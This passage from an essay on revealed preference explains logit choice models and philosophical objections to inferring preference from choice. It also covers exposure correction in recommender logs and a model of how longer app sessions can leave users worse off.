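Adding 100 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. We therefore can't identify the level of utility, even with unlimited data. As Zeng and colleagues note, fixing the value of one reference option removes this ambiguity. For example, we could set "put the phone down" at zero and measure each clip against it, provided that the log shows when the user had that option in mind.

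The data don't identify the size of the noise either. If $s$ is its scale, the probability depends on $(u(a) - u(b))/s$, so the data identify each person's utility differences only in units of her own noise. When the woman picks quarrels over lessons 80 per cent of the time, this ratio is $\ln 4$, or 1.39. A mild preference with little noise could produce that ratio, as could a strong preference with a lot of noise. If Cara picks quarrels 95 per cent of the time, her ratio is $\ln 19$, or 2.94. Her preference for quarrels over lessons may be about twice as strong, or she may only be more consistent.

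Even this depends on reading the frequencies as the result of preference plus noise. Zeng and colleagues describe another model with almost the same form, in which a person weighs the reward from an option against the cost of departing from a default pattern of behaviour. If $\pi_0(a)$ is how often she would choose $a$ by default, $r(a)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is how costly it is to depart from the default, then

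$$P(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}}$$

Suppose the app's autoplay makes quarrels four times as likely as lessons by default, and both give her the same reward. She then watches quarrels 80 per cent of the time. A simple logit model fitted to her log would give quarrels an estimated reward 1.39 higher than lessons. To separate the effect of the default from that of the reward, an observer needs to know the default or see what she watches under a different one.

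### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's rule implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. This lets an analyst compare two items without listing every other option, but it gives strange results when some options are close substitutes.

Suppose commuters in a town can drive or take a blue bus, and half choose each. The bus company then paints half its buses red. Nobody cares about the colour, so we would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take buses of each colour. Under Luce's rule, however, the odds between car and blue bus must stay at 1 to 1, and the red bus must be as popular as the blue one because it is just as good. The rule therefore predicts that each option gets a third of the commuters, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to the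 bus just because some buses were repainted.

The error comes from assuming that each option has its own independent noise. The things that draw someone to the blue bus on a particular morning, such as rain or a full car park, draw them equally to the red bus. Economists deal with this by letting the noise of similar options be correlated. In a nested logit model, for instance, a commuter chooses first between car and bus, and then between buses.

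An analyst can infer different preferences from the same log of choices, depending on the choice model. Suppose an app repeatedly shows a person eleven clips, ten of nearly identical quarrels and one of a lesson, and she picks a quarrel ten times out of eleven. Under Luce's rule, each clip gets one eleventh of her choices, so the analyst infers that the lesson has the same utility as each quarrel. If the analyst instead assumes that she first decides between a quarrel and a lesson, and then takes any quarrel, her odds are 10 to 1 in favour of quarrels, which implies a utility difference of $\ln 10$, or 2.30.

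### A recommender's loss as a choice model

For each pair of an item $i$ that user $u$ consumed and an item $j$ that she didn't, the loss that Rendle and colleagues proposed contains the term

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}\right)$$

If the recommender's scores are utilities, σ of the difference is the logit probability of choosing $i$ over $j$, and this term is the negative logarithm of that probability. Minimizing the sum of these terms maximizes the probability of the assumed choices, which is how economists usually estimate a logit model. The penalty on large numbers is an addition to that method, and it has some effect on the result. If someone always chose quarrels over lessons, for example, the best-fitting difference would be infinite without the penalty.

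The same formula can be fitted to very different data. An economist fitting a two-option logit normally has records of people who faced both options. Zeng and colleagues describe the same formula being used to train language models, where a labeller compares two answers to one question and marks the better one. The recommender has no such comparison. If the woman finished 120 clips and the app holds a million, the loss treats nearly 120 million pairs of clips as choices, although the app played her only about 180 clips that evening. In most of these pairs, she had no chance to choose the losing clip.

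The same limits on what can be identified apply here. Adding a constant to all of one user's scores doesn't change the differences between them. The scores can therefore rank clips for Ben, but a higher score for Ben than for Cara isn't evidence that he would enjoy the clip more. A system with one concert seat to give away couldn't use these scores to choose between Ben and Cara.

### Choices that don't match preferences

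The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in a series of papers that even good records of real choices can fail to reveal people's preferences. His 1973 paper *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Two prisoners who follow a moral code against informing may both keep silent. An observer who took their choices at face value would conclude that each prefers the longer sentence, even though each may be keeping silent only because he thinks confessing is wrong.

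In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen called this kind of motive commitment and distinguished it from sympathy. If hearing about torture makes someone ill and she acts to stop it, she acts out of sympathy, and her own welfare improves when it stops. If hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she acts because she thinks torture is wrong, she acts out of commitment and might leave herself worse off. Sen argued that commitment separates choice from welfare, and that economists who use the word "preference" for both can't describe the difference.

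*Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives examples in which the choice between two options depends on what else is on the menu. A polite guest who finds one apple left in the fruit bowl takes nothing, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. He chooses nothing over an apple from the smaller menu, and an apple over nothing from the larger one, which breaks the weak axiom. Yet he knows what he wants, which is to have an apple without taking the last one. Menus can also carry information. Someone invited to tea by a distant acquaintance might accept, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option changes her estimate of what tea at that house would be like.

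Describing the options more finely can restore consistency. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" count as different options, the guest never reverses himself. But Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, points out that a person who takes an apple and leaves a banana may prefer apples, or prefer to leave the banana for someone else, or prefer whatever is on the left. An observer who wants to allow for everything she might care about has to include it all in the description, down to the place and the day of the week. The same option then never appears twice, so no set of choices can be inconsistent. Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about the goods they get, which Schwarz thinks often misrepresents people's values. Recommenders do something similar when they record a choice as an item's identification number.

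### Why beliefs matter

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, raises a different objection, that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the person believed. Beck illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what he eats next.

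People can be unsure, so we need to ask how confident they were in a belief as well as whether it was true. In Schwarz's example, someone suspects that the apple on offer is made of wax. Suppose she values a real apple at 10, a banana at 6 and a wax apple at 0, and thinks the apple is wax with probability $w$. Taking it is worth $10(1 - w)$ to her on average, so she takes the banana once $w$ passes 0.4, even though she strongly prefers real apples to bananas.

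Hausman also answers Sen's cases differently. He takes preferences, in economics, to be total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that take in everything the person considers relevant to her choice, including moral commitments. On this view the silent prisoner prefers silence, all things considered, and, as Beck notes, nobody chooses against her preferences. Both philosophers accept that silence may be bad for the prisoner, but Sen would say he chose against his preference, while Hausman would say he preferred something that may be bad for him. The difference matters to an engineer because, if Hausman's usage is right, a recommender could estimate every preference correctly and still leave people worse off.

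### Two defences

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied to economists who wanted to use psychology and brain science to test economic models. In their view, economic data can "at best" reveal what a person wants or has chosen in a particular situation. They argued that if a psychological finding suggests a theory that predicts different choices, economists can test it on choices, and if the theory predicts the same choices, the change is empty. On this account, failing to describe people's thoughts is no objection to a utility function, because it was never meant to describe them.

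In Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), the economist Noah Smith objects that this throws away useful evidence. Share prices depend both on how investors feel about risk and on what they expect to happen, and an analyst can't tell from prices alone which of the two has changed. A survey of expectations could help to separate them, and it might also predict later prices. Smith's example, a version of Hausman's problem, suggests that an analyst who looks only at past choices may predict future ones less well, though it doesn't refute Gul and Pesendorfer's point that theories should be tested on choices.

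Thoma (2020) accepts more of the objection, arguing in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that the theory needs only a "limited mentalism", which applies to the options and not to the preferences. The economist describes the options as the person saw them, so that Sam chose "what looked like avocado cream", and can still treat his preference as a pattern in what he chooses. According to Beck, Thoma sets two conditions on the description. It must fit the person's beliefs about what her actions are and what they will lead to, and it must include any feature she perceives that would change her choice.

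Beck replies that the second condition brings back what Thoma wanted to leave out. If a feature would change someone's choice, the obvious explanation is that she cares about it, so an economist who works out which features to include is already collecting information about her motives. Schwarz makes a more practical complaint, using the example of someone who knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but is wrong about which is which and picks up the petrol. The labels "taking the water" and "taking the petrol" seem to fit her beliefs about her options, yet an observer who used them would conclude that she prefers petrol.

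If a preference is only a pattern in choices, "she watched the quarrel because she prefers quarrels" explains little more than "she watched it because she watches them". Beck thinks economists do use preferences to explain choices, so they must mean some state of the person that produces the pattern. The distinction also matters for prediction. In an example of Thoma's, a woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. An observer who has seen only ordinary days can summarise her choices perfectly as "coffee over tea". Beck points out that this summary is false as a claim about what produces her choices, and would wrongly predict coffee on the day of a meeting.

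Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) proposes that economists work in two steps. They should first describe options and preferences in whatever way best captures people's choices in the setting they study. They can then ask which mental states explain the patterns, and the answer will often be a concern with one aspect of a thing, such as the taste of coffee, rather than an overall ranking. This seems right for recommenders. An engineer can use a score to summarise what someone tends to watch without deciding what it corresponds to in that person's mind, but no one can say that the score measures what the person wants until the second step is done.

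Both replies defend revealed preference as a description of choice, not as evidence that people are better off with what they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer use "welfare" to mean how well institutions such as markets perform when judged by people's preferences, which they take as given. They call it "a form of social activism" to recommend that people should want something else. Smith answers that choosing this standard is itself a moral decision, since data on choices can't determine how to measure welfare. He adds that, in practice, most opinion has sided with Gul and Pesendorfer. Their standard has the merit of deferring to people about their own lives, but a platform that adopts it can't also cite its click rates as proof that its users are doing well.

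### Six conditions

Choosing A over B reveals a preference for A only if all of the following conditions hold, at least roughly.

1. The observer knows what the options were. A log of clicks alone doesn't meet this condition, because it lists only what people clicked. Many platforms also record what they put on the screen, which helps a good deal, but options outside the app, such as going to bed, are still missing.

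2. The person noticed the options and gave them some attention. An app that fills the screen with one clip at a time comes fairly close for that clip, if she was looking. A page of forty thumbnails doesn't, since she may have considered only three or four of them.

3. She had correct beliefs about what she was choosing. Clicks often fail here, since she clicks before she has seen the item. Watching to the end is better evidence, although she may have been waiting for something that never came. Someone who has bought the same coffee for years knows what is in the packet.

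4. Her preferences stayed the same over the period that the observer pools together. That is plausible for one evening and doubtful for three years of history. A change of taste and a run of random choices can look alike in a log, and models that give more weight to recent actions only partly deal with this.

5. Her choice followed her preference. A log can't confirm this, because it would look the same if she had acted from habit, let autoplay decide, or kept watching against her own judgement. The condition is more credible when a choice costs money or effort, as with a considered purchase, than when it takes a flick of the thumb.

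6. The menu didn't itself alter the preference. A shop with the same shelves for everyone may come close. A personalised feed normally can't rely on this condition, because the system picks each menu using her earlier choices, and what it shows her may change what she wants next. The menu may also tempt her. Gul and Pesendorfer developed a theory of people who would rather not have a tempting option available at all. Deleting the app would be a choice of that kind, and the click log would show only that the clicks had stopped.

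## What do the items a person did not choose tell us?

As Hu and colleagues warned, a blank in the table isn't necessarily a rejection. The woman may have swiped the clip away, missed it because it was sixth on the page and she looked at only four thumbnails, or never been offered it. A log of completed clips looks the same in each case. Liang, Charlin and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, give the example of a restaurant-goer who lives in New York. The New York restaurants she hasn't visited are some evidence about her taste, but the ones in Las Vegas are almost none.

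The log does not record exposure, meaning whether the system showed the person an item and how prominently. People click more on items near the top of a list partly because they are more likely to look there, an effect called position bias.

Liang and colleagues estimate exposure and taste together. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the app showed her a particular clip, and the log has no record of her finishing it. If she finishes 80 per cent of such clips when she sees them, the probability that she saw this one and passed it over is

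$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} = 0.17$$

If she finishes only 10 per cent of them, it is 0.47. The method therefore gives a blank less weight when the model predicts that she will like the clip, whereas the 2008 television model gave every blank the same weight. It matched or outperformed that model on four datasets, including music listening and visits to restaurants and other venues. But if the model wrongly predicts that she will love quarrels, the method will treat the ones she ignored as clips she probably didn't see, so the mistake can persist. A record of what was on her screen would show whether those clips had appeared there.

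### Data missing not at random

Statisticians say that data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the values, as when a disk fault wipes a tenth of the log. A weaker condition, confusingly called missing at random, allows the gaps to depend on recorded values but not on the missing ones. This condition would hold if an app stopped showing the woman lessons only because she had abandoned several recorded ones. An analyst with a correct model of people's tastes can ignore these gaps. Data are missing not at random if the missing value affects whether it is recorded, for instance because people don't rate songs they feel indifferent about. The analyst then also has to model how the gaps arise.

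Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested whether people's opinions of songs affect which ones they rate, using data from LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In 2006 they asked each participant to rate ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, and compared these ratings with those the same people had given to songs they chose to rate. The analysis covered 5,400 people. Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. About 65 per cent of participants said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94 per cent said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 37 per cent for songs they felt neutral about.

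The difference came mostly from which songs people had rated, rather than from people being harsher in the survey. About 1,700 of the survey ratings, from the full group of nearly 36,000 participants, were for songs that the same person had rated before, and the old and new ratings agreed well.

### Dividing by exposure

Suppose an app records 1,000 sessions. It shows item A in 900 of them, and people click it in 20 per cent of those. It shows item B in 100, and people click it in 40 per cent of those.

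| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the item on screen | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks in the log | 180 | 40 |
| Clicks divided by exposure | 180 / 0.9 = 200 | 40 / 0.1 = 400 |

By clicks alone, A looks more than four times as popular as B. The last row estimates how many clicks each item would have had if the app had shown it in every session, and by that estimate B would have had twice as many as A.

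To see why the division works, let $O$ be 1 if the app shows an item in a session and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the person would click it on seeing it. The log records a click, $Y = 1$, only if both are 1, so $Y = O \times R$. Write $\theta$ for the probability that $O = 1$, which statisticians call the propensity, and $\gamma$ for the probability that $R = 1$. If $O$ and $R$ are independent, then

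$$E\!\left[\frac{Y}{\theta}\right] = \frac{E[O]\,E[R]}{\theta} = \frac{\theta\gamma}{\theta} = \gamma$$

Dividing each click by its propensity therefore gives, on average, the click rate under full exposure. This method is called inverse propensity scoring. Each click on B counts as ten, because each session that included B represents itself and nine that didn't. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) put the same weights into the loss that trains a matrix factorisation model. They proved that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss that could be calculated if every $R$ were known.

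In this example, an engineer who has a record of what was on screen can simply divide B's 40 clicks by its 100 appearances. She needs the weights when the app is more likely to show an item to people who will click it, as recommenders are designed to do. Suppose people would click B in 40 per cent of Sunday-morning sessions but only 10 per cent of the rest, and that 100 of the 1,000 sessions are on Sunday mornings. Under full exposure B would get 40 + 90 = 130 clicks. If the app shows B in 90 per cent of the Sunday sessions and 10 per cent of the others, B gets 36 clicks on Sundays and 9 at other times, from 180 appearances. Applying that 25 per cent click rate to all 1,000 sessions gives an estimate of 250 clicks, which puts B ahead of A. Dividing each click by its own session's propensity gives the correct total, 36/0.9 + 9/0.1 = 130.

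### Recommendations as treatments

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. A doctor sees how patients did on the drugs they took and wants to know how they would have done on others. Medical statisticians already used inverse propensity scoring for that question, so Schnabel and colleagues applied it to ratings.

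"Recommendations as Treatments" tested ways of evaluating predictions on data where the right answer was known. It took 100,000 film ratings, filled in the gaps with matrix factorisation, adjusted the results to a realistic spread of stars and treated the full table of 944 users and 1,683 films as the truth. About 5 per cent of the table was then revealed, with low ratings much less likely to appear, as in real data. The paper used each method to estimate the error in deliberately flawed predictions. One set was perfect except that it gave five stars to some films that people had rated one. Another gave five stars to the same number of films that people had rated four. Each mistake in the first set was four times as large, so the average error across the whole table was 0.102 stars, against 0.026 for the second set. On the visible ratings alone, the averages were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse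 predictions looked about sixteen times better. People seldom rate films they hate, so the visible ratings included very few of the larger mistakes. When each visible rating was weighted by the inverse of its chance of being revealed, the averages came out at 0.102 and 0.026, the same as the true errors.

Schnabel and colleagues then trained models on real ratings that people had chosen to give, and tested them on ratings of random items. On the LaunchCast data, the mean squared error was 1.891 without weights and 0.989 with them, so a typical error fell from about 1.4 stars to 1.0. In a second test, they asked 290 paid online workers to shop for a coat in a mock store with 300 coats, then rate 24 they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weights reduced the mean squared error only from 1.202 to 1.093 in this test.

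The large gain on the song data came partly from information that the unweighted model did not have. The researchers estimated the propensities using 5 per cent of the random ratings, from which they learned how common each star value really was. For the coats, they estimated propensities from facts such as the shopper's age group and whether the store had promoted the coat, which is closer to what a company without random data could do.

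### When the correction fails

If the app never shows the boatbuilding film, its propensity and number of clicks are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. More data doesn't help. A model can still predict from the woodworking lesson she saved that she would like the film, but that prediction relies on an assumption about similar items, not on a correction for exposure.

The propensities may also be wrong. If engineers think the app showed B in 5 per cent of sessions when the true figure was 10, they will estimate 800 clicks instead of 400. If they think it was 20 per cent, they will estimate 200, the same as for A. Companies can log what they put on the screen, but outside researchers often have only the clicks. In one experiment, Saito and colleagues estimated an item's exposure as the square root of its clicks divided by the clicks of the most popular item. In the example above,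 A's exposure would be 1 and B's would be √(40/180), or 0.47, so the corrected counts would be 180 and 85, with A still well ahead. A method that infers exposure from clicks can't fully separate an item that few people saw from one that few people liked. Saito and colleagues' method still ranked the LaunchCast songs better than the uncorrected methods on almost every measure.

A log of what was on screen doesn't show where people looked. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, measured this on a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with the one at a random rank between 1 and 21. An article is just as relevant at rank 10 as at rank 1, so the drop in its click rate shows how much less often people look at rank 10. At the rank where people looked least, they looked about 12 per cent as often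 as at the top. The researchers used these figures to weight three weeks of ordinary clicks and trained a new ranking on them. In live tests against a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, it won 95 searches, lost 60 and tied 102.

Such corrections don't always help. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the original experiments on a large set of logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, none of the four methods tested that correct for position bias beat a method that ignored it.

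Even with correct propensities, the estimate can be very noisy. In a single session, the variance of $Y/\theta$ is

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\theta} - \gamma\right)$$

which grows quickly as $\theta$ shrinks. Over 1,000 sessions, A's estimate of 200 has a standard deviation of about 13 clicks and B's estimate of 400 has one of about 62. If the app had shown B in only 1 per cent of sessions, the log would hold about four clicks on it, and the standard deviation would be 200.

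Engineers often limit this by clipping, or raising any propensity below a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, B's standard deviation halves to 31, but its estimate falls to 200 and its lead over A disappears. Engineers can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions, which cuts B's standard deviation to about 49 but introduces a small bias. Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating small propensities did little harm while underestimating them could do a lot of harm, which is an argument for clipping.

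### Showing things at random

A platform can avoid estimating propensities by setting them itself. In April and May 2022, the short-video company Kuaishou replaced some videos in people's feeds with ones drawn at random from a pool, without telling them. Every video in the pool had the same chance of appearing, so someone who had never had a woodworking clip in her feed might now get one. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting data, which cover 27,285 users and about 1.19 million random showings over two weeks. The app recorded twelve kinds of response, including likes, "hate" and viewing time.

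The random videos came from a pool of 7,583, while the ordinary feed drew on some 32 million over the month. Each person saw about 43 random videos on average, which is enough to test a recommender across many users but too few to learn much about any one of them. Each random video also replaced one that the system expected the person to prefer. Gao and colleagues mention that experiments on live users may reduce engagement, and they kept the rate of random videos secret for commercial reasons.

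### Removing an option

Randomisation determines which items appear on the screen, but a person may still overlook some of them. Economists and marketers use the term "consideration set" for the options she notices and weighs. An observer who knows nothing about this set can't infer her preferences from her choices, because she may have considered only the item she picked each time. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows that one modest assumption is enough to recover some of her preferences.

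Let $\Gamma(S)$ be the options she considers when the menu is $S$. They assume that removing an option she had overlooked doesn't change what she considers:

$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus \{y\}) \quad \text{whenever } y \notin \Gamma(S)$$

A person's way of narrowing down her options is called an attention filter if removing an item she ignores doesn't change which items she considers. Someone who looks only at the first page of search results has an attention filter, because she sees the same results when one on page three disappears. Someone who considers only the three cheapest suppliers has one too.

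Suppose she chooses $x$ from a menu, but chooses something else once $y$ is gone. If she had overlooked $y$, she would consider the same options with or without it, and $x$ would still be the best of them. Her choice changed, so she must have considered $y$ and still picked $x$, which means she prefers $x$ to $y$. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that these comparisons, and the chains built from them, are all that choices reveal under this assumption.

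They give an example of a shop where ordinary revealed preference would mislead. A customer likes oatcakes best, then muesli, then granola, then cornflakes. (The original uses letters instead of foods.) She visits only the first aisle, which has room for two products. Cornflakes and granola always go there if they are in stock. Muesli comes in a big box that won't fit beside the cornflakes, and oatcakes go there only if nothing else fills the space. With all four in stock, she buys granola. When the cornflakes sell out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she buys that. When the granola sells out too, oatcakes take its place and she buys them.

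An observer who sees only her purchases can infer that she prefers granola to cornflakes, because removing the cornflakes made her switch from granola to something else. Removing the granola made her switch from muesli, so she prefers muesli to granola, and therefore to cornflakes. Yet she never buys muesli while the shop has cornflakes, and if those are the only two products, she buys the cornflakes. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had proposed that one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes chooses the first and never the second. By that test, cornflakes are better for her than muesli.

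An observer using this method learns nothing about a person's preferences if her choices satisfy the weak axiom, because removing an option she didn't choose never changes what she picks. She may have considered every option, or noticed only the one she took. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding other evidence of attention, such as eye-tracking or online shops' records of what people look at.

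The assumption can also fail on a screen. Suppose she looks only at the first and third thumbnails on a page and picks the third. If the app removes the second, the clips below it move up, and the fourth, which she hadn't seen, takes third place. She might choose that one instead, and the observer would wrongly conclude that she had considered the removed clip and liked it less than her original choice.

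A platform that randomises what it shows can produce the menus this argument needs, but it has to compare groups because it can't observe the same person on the same evening both with and without a lesson on the page. If 50 per cent of people choose a quarrel when a lesson is also on the page, and 45 per cent do when it isn't, then in large groups at least 5 per cent of people must choose the quarrel only when the lesson is there. If their attention works as a filter, they noticed the lesson and liked it less than the quarrel. Inverse propensity scoring with a single click rate per item would miss this because it ignores what else is on the page.

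### Netflix's measurements

*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Netflix uses across several of its recommenders to measure how much each item contributes to engagement. One part of the system varies what it shows and logs the probability of each selection. Analysts then estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if an item were removed and the recommender replaced it with the next-best alternative.

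For complex systems with several stages, they split the answer into two factors:

$$\text{incrementality} = \text{irreplaceability} \times \text{universality}$$

Irreplaceability is the difference in engagement between sessions with and without the item, among sessions where it was a candidate. If the system had a probability $\pi$ of including the item, sessions with it get a weight of $1/\pi$ and sessions without it get $1/(1-\pi)$. Universality is the share of all sessions in which the item is a candidate. Suppose a row of Nordic thrillers on the homepage is a candidate in half of all sessions, and including it in those sessions raises the share with a click from 38 to 40 per cent. Its incrementality, the product of irreplaceability and universality, is then one percentage point. The row might get far more clicks than that, but most would come from people who would otherwise have clicked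 something else.

To check the estimates, Netflix removed rows from some users' homepages in 11 experiments and measured the loss of engagement. The estimates fitted the measured losses with an R² of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The analysts had clipped extreme propensities and left out rows with fewer than 100 observations. This is good evidence that the method can predict how much engagement falls when a row is removed, at least for rows with enough data.

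Masatlioglu and colleagues remove an unchosen option to find out how a person ranks it, whereas Guo and colleagues remove an item to find out how much total engagement depends on it. An item can score close to zero on Guo and colleagues' measure because nobody noticed it or because there was a good substitute. If a feed contains ten nearly identical quarrels, removing one will barely reduce engagement, however much people enjoy quarrels.

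### What the corrected clicks measure

Saito and colleagues call the corrected quantity "relevance" and say the aim is to find items that users are genuinely interested in. But their model assumes that people click an item exactly when they see it and it is relevant to them. Under that assumption, relevance is just the chance that someone who sees an item will click it. Netflix's measure has a similar limit, since it defines engagement as clicks or, over a longer period, whether people keep using the service.

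Mistaken clicks don't always harm the ranking. Joachims and colleagues prove that the best ranking stays the same if people click the relevant results they see at one fixed rate and the irrelevant ones at a lower fixed rate. If those rates are 90 and 10 per cent, an item that 20 per cent of people want gets clicks from 26 per cent of those who see it, and an item that 40 per cent want gets clicks from 42 per cent, so the order is still right.

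The proof needs the rate of mistaken clicks to be the same for every item. Suppose A is a plainly labelled joinery lesson, clicked only by the 20 per cent of people who want it. B is the quarrel with the misleading caption about the shop's owner. Only 10 per cent of people would want B if they knew what was in it. They all click, and so does a third of everyone else because of the caption, for a total of 40 per cent. The corrected figures of 200 and 400 are then correct as counts of clicks, even though twice as many people want A as want B. If the app shows B in all 1,000 sessions, 300 of its 400 clicks will come from people who wanted the clip that the caption described.

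## How can people use something more and benefit less?

Even if the app kept a perfect record of what was on the woman's screen and how long she watched, it would only measure her use. A company that wants to serve her would still have to decide whether more use means more benefit. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model in which more use can mean either more benefit or less. They assumed that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so advertising and greed don't explain why users can benefit less. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it out of kindness, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away.

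### Two systems in one session

The model divides a person into an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the item in front of her, and a reflective "system 2", which looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability $p$, and if it does, she continues without considering whether to stop. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability $q$. Once it loses interest, the rest of the session is worth nothing to it. Until then, an item is worth $v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if she spent it elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content and $q$ its "span".

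A session then has two phases, and in the first she is still interested. Let $L$ be the expected number of items she views in this phase. She views one item, and with probability $q$ she is still interested and can expect to view $L$ more, so $L = 1 + qL$, which gives $L = 1/(1-q)$. Each of these items leaves her better off by $v - W$.

In the second phase she would like to leave, but she can't until an item fails to catch system 1. Let $M$ be the expected number of these extra items. With probability $p$ she views one more and is then in the same position again, so $M = p(1 + M)$, which gives $M = p/(1-p)$. Each extra item costs her $W$, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases together gives

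$$\text{expected items} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{expected benefit} = \frac{v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 foresees all of this. If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Let $W = 1$ and $v = 1.5$, so an item she wants is worth 1.5 times as much as the time it takes.

| $p$ | $q$ | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
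| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none (a visit would last 19 items) | 0 (a visit would cost her 4) |
| 0 | 13/14 | 14 | 7 |

Sessions average 14 items in both the second row and the last. In one case the app has become harder to stop using, and her benefit has fallen from 5 to 1. In the other it has held her interest for longer, and her benefit has risen from 5 to 7. An engineer who sees the average session grow from 10 items to 14 when testing a new feed can't tell from that number which has happened.

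The same problem comes up in lawsuits and regulation. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) distinguish two kinds of feature that increase the time people spend: those that make people want to allow themselves more time in future, and those that make them want to restrict it. They also point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it, as the woman does when she views 14 items for a benefit of 1.

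### Why maximising use removes the benefit

Suppose the platform can change only $p$, in steps as small as it likes, to make sessions as long as possible. Sessions get longer as $p$ rises, as long as she keeps coming. If she still gets some benefit at the current value, the platform can lengthen sessions by raising $p$ a little further without driving her away. Sessions are therefore longest where her benefit is exactly zero, which in this example is at $p = 5/6$.

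If the platform goes any further, she quits. Its engineers would see her sessions lengthen steadily from 10 items to 15 and then stop without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people, often among the heaviest users, who announce that they are deleting their accounts.

Across many people the loss would be more gradual, because the value of their time elsewhere varies. When $p$ is 0, anyone whose time elsewhere is worth less than 1.5 will visit. When $p$ is 0.8, the expected benefit is $15 - 14W$, so everyone whose time is worth more than about 1.07 stays away. Raising $q$ to 13/14 instead drives nobody away. Sessions last 14 items in both cases, but fewer people visit when $p$ is raised, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at both session length and the number of visitors.

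### The feeds a platform could offer

A platform controls $p$, $q$ and $v$ only indirectly, through choices such as the topic and length of clips. Each choice produces a feed with some combination of the three numbers. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can produce its "content manifold". Whether longer sessions mean that users benefit more depends on which combinations are in that set.

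One way to vary a feed is to mix different kinds of content, and they prove that each number for the mixture is the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. Suppose quarrels have a $p$ of 0.9, lessons have a $p$ of 0.3, and the two are otherwise alike. A feed with five quarrels for every lesson has a $p$ of 0.8 and gives the woman a benefit of 1, but she wouldn't open a feed of only quarrels.

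In a more realistic case, she also likes the content that appeals to her impulses when she reflects on it. Let $v$ be $1.5 + 0.4p$, with $q$ still at 0.9. As $p$ rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions grow from 10 items to 11 and her benefit grows from 5 to 6, so an engineer who follows session length does her some good. After that, the extra items reduce her benefit by more than the improvement in quality adds. At $p = 0.8$ she views 14 items and gains 4.2, and sessions are longest at about 18.6 items, where she gains nothing. An engineer who saw use and benefit rise together at first, and trusted session length from then on, would end up at that point.

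Use can also rise while benefit falls even when the user has no impulses. For example, a feed might spread the explanation of a repair over a series of videos when one short video would do. If $v$ drops to 1.2 and $q$ rises to 0.95, with $p$ at 0, the average session doubles to 20 items while the benefit falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must have either a higher $p$, or a higher $q$ and a lower $v$, than that feed.

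Maximising use is therefore fairly safe when nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. Suppose no feed has a $p$ above 0.05, every feed's average value is within 0.05 of 1.5, and she views 10 items per session on the feed that is best for her. Their theorem then guarantees that choosing the feed with the longest sessions leaves her at most about 1.1 worse off than the best feed would. They compare such a platform to a host serving salad, who can keep refilling the bowl.

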